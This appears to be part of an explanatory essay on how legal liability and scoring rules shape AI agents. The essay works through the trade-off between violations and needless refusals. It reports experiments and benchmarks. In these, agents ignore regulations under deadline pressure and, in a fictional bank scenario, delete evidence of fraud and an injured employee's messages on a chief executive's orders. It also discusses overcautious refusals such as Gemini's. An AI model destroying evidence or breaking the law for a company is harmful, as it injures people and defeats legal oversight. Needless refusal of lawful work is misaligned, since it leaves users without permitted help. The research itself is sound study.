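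Tests could also reward excessive caution. If the minimum score for government agents counted only violations, an agent that did nothing would pass. The evaluations that Kolt and colleagues outline focus on whether systems comply with the law and reason about it properly. One standard discussed at the workshop would treat an AI as unreasonable if it injured people more often than all the humans and AI systems doing the same activity. An agent might meet that standard by declining every difficult case.

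*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests for both errors by labelling each task as one where the agent should act or abstain. In some tasks, the agent discovers a reason to stop partway through, such as a legal order to preserve the files it is about to delete. The agent can pass by completing the safe parts and refusing the rest. The test excludes runs in which the AI provider's own filter blocks the request, so it may understate how often a customer would be refused.

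The argument that liability would make agents overcautious still rests mainly on an analogy with banks and their employees. Neither the original proposal nor the workshop tested it. There is better evidence that developers can make a model too cautious by accident. O'Keefe and colleagues quote Google, which admitted that its Gemini model had become "way more cautious than we intended" and was refusing harmless requests. But Google said this after a controversy over Gemini's images of people, so it is weak evidence about the effect of legal liability.

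Liability may also be too weak to have much effect. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) imagines a founder who runs a company with AI agents and no human oversight, and notes that it could be hard to hold the founder responsible for what the agents do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that no technical system yet assigns liability between agents and the people behind them in real time.

Insurance can weaken the incentive further. According to the workshop proceedings, liability makes insured developers safer only if insurers price the risk accurately or help reduce it, and insurance doesn't seem to have improved cybersecurity much. But some developers have more reason to prevent violations because they have promised to defend their customers against certain legal claims.

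### One unsettled question under two scoring rules

Suppose a shop tells its agent to collect prices every night from a competitor's public website. The site's terms forbid this, but lawyers disagree about whether it is illegal. There is a 30% chance that a court would find it illegal.

In the first training set-up, the agent loses 10 points for a violation and nothing else affects its score. It loses 3 points on average if it goes ahead and none if it refuses, so its best policy is to refuse. The agent's threshold is zero, like that of the employee in the first example.

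In the second set-up, the agent loses 5 points for refusing a lawful task. The task has a 70% chance of being lawful, so refusing now loses 3.5 points on average. Going ahead is better because it still loses only 3. As in the drug approval calculation, the threshold is the penalty for a needless refusal divided by the sum of the two penalties, which is 5/15 here, or about 33%. The agent would still refuse at a 40% risk, which is the right decision if the points reflect the actual harm from each error.

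The agent could also ask a lawyer, which would lower its score by half a point. The lawyer can't settle the question but can reduce the uncertainty. Suppose the advice lowers the estimated risk to 10% six times out of ten and raises it to 60% the other four times. Under the second scoring rule, the agent would go ahead at 10% and refuse at 60%.

| Response | Only violations scored | Both errors scored |
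|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | −3 | −3 |
| Refuse | 0 | −3.5 |
| Ask, then decide | −0.5 | −1.9 |

Asking for legal advice is the agent's best option when both violations and needless refusals are penalized. If only violations are penalized, asking loses the agent half a point with no benefit, because it can avoid any penalty by refusing.

The second set-up works only if the training labels reflect the disagreement among lawyers. Suppose ten lawyers review the request and three consider it unlawful. If the trainer picks one lawyer's opinion at random each time, the agent learns that the risk is about 30%. If the majority decides, it learns that the request is lawful. If a single objection counts as a violation, it learns to refuse, even though the scoring penalizes needless refusals.

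Developers could instead reward finished tasks, since an agent that refuses everything is useless. If finishing earned 4 points whether or not the task was lawful, and needless refusals carried no penalty, the threshold would be 4/10, or 40%. But if the grader missed half of all violations, the threshold would rise to 80%, and the agent would collect the prices even if a court would probably rule against the shop. If developers penalized needless refusals instead of rewarding finished tasks, the same grading failure would raise the threshold from 33% to only 50%.

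These figures describe the best policy under each rule, but a trained model may not learn that policy. In the trivia experiments, a penalty for wrong answers led some models to stop answering even questions they would almost certainly have got right.

### Agents that break rules for the company

Current agents, by contrast, often undercomply. In the purchasing experiment, the models' overall compliance across the different wordings and fines ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%. Compliance fell sharply in most models when a policy from the company's board put cost first or when an employee claimed the purchase was urgent. With the vaguely worded regulation, a small fine and an urgent deadline, ten of the twelve models never chose a certified supplier, and the other two did so less than 10% of the time.

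Telling the models to follow all laws regardless of what the user wanted brought Qwen back to 100% under the same deadline, but none of the others exceeded 45%. The models mentioned the regulation in 96% of the violations that the researchers classified, so they had not simply overlooked it.

Okamoto and colleagues suggest that models' training to be helpful to the user may outweigh their training to respect the law. They didn't test this explanation directly, because they compared finished models rather than varying the training. They also excluded trials in which a model named no supplier, which made up 0.2% to 12.7% of trials depending on the model. Some of those could have been overcautious refusals.

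News of enforcement against others strongly affected some models. With the vague wording and the small fine, telling Grok 4.1 Fast that another company had been fined raised its compliance from 8% to 92%. Paper mills also responded to fines on their neighbours, though much less strongly. Unlike the mills, which had their own money at stake, Grok was only reacting to a sentence in its instructions.

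In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) tested a much more serious crime. Sixteen models played an agent that monitored messages at a fictional bank, with instructions to protect the bank's profits and obey the chief executive. An employee who had found evidence of fraud went to meet the chief executive, then sent a message saying he was trapped and bleeding in the basement. The chief executive told the agent that he had dealt with the employee "permanently" and ordered it to delete the employee's messages.

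Each model faced the scenario ten times. The agents deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs, and in 85 of those they reasoned openly about the fraud or violence first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never deleted anything. A test that counted only illegal acts would give Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2 the same perfect score, even though GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the injured man every time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

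The scenario pushed the agents hard towards the company's side, and all 160 runs used the same prompt. The results show that some models will put a company's orders above the law, but not how often they would in ordinary work. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests whether agents break European Union law when they carry out harmless-looking requests, which is closer to ordinary work. Larger models were not consistently more lawful, and giving agents the text of the relevant regulation improved compliance but did not guarantee it.

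None of these experiments rules out that training agents to follow the law could make them overcautious. The models had received general training in helpfulness and safety, and the researchers did not retrain them with penalties for legal violations. The same model could also both break a clear rule when a manager is in a hurry and refuse lawful work that merely sounds suspicious.

### Customers who want fewer refusals

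Customers may also push developers away from caution. O'Keefe and colleagues call every built-in legal constraint "a tax on the principal's goals", where the principal is the person or company the agent works for. They expect healthy demand for AI henchmen if the law allows them, because many ordinary people might not mind an agent that cuts a few corners. They offer no sales figures or experiments to support this prediction.

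A developer has a reason to reduce false alarms if customers leave because its agent refuses lawful work, and a reason to allow more misses if they leave because the agent won't break the law. The developer may see only that customers left after a refusal, and make the agent more permissive in general.

Kolt and colleagues point out that obeying the law could also be a selling point, particularly in fields such as healthcare and finance, because it reduces liability risk for customers and developers. They call this possible advantage an "alignment subsidy", as opposed to an "alignment tax", and say it is an open empirical question whether following the law makes AI systems perform worse.
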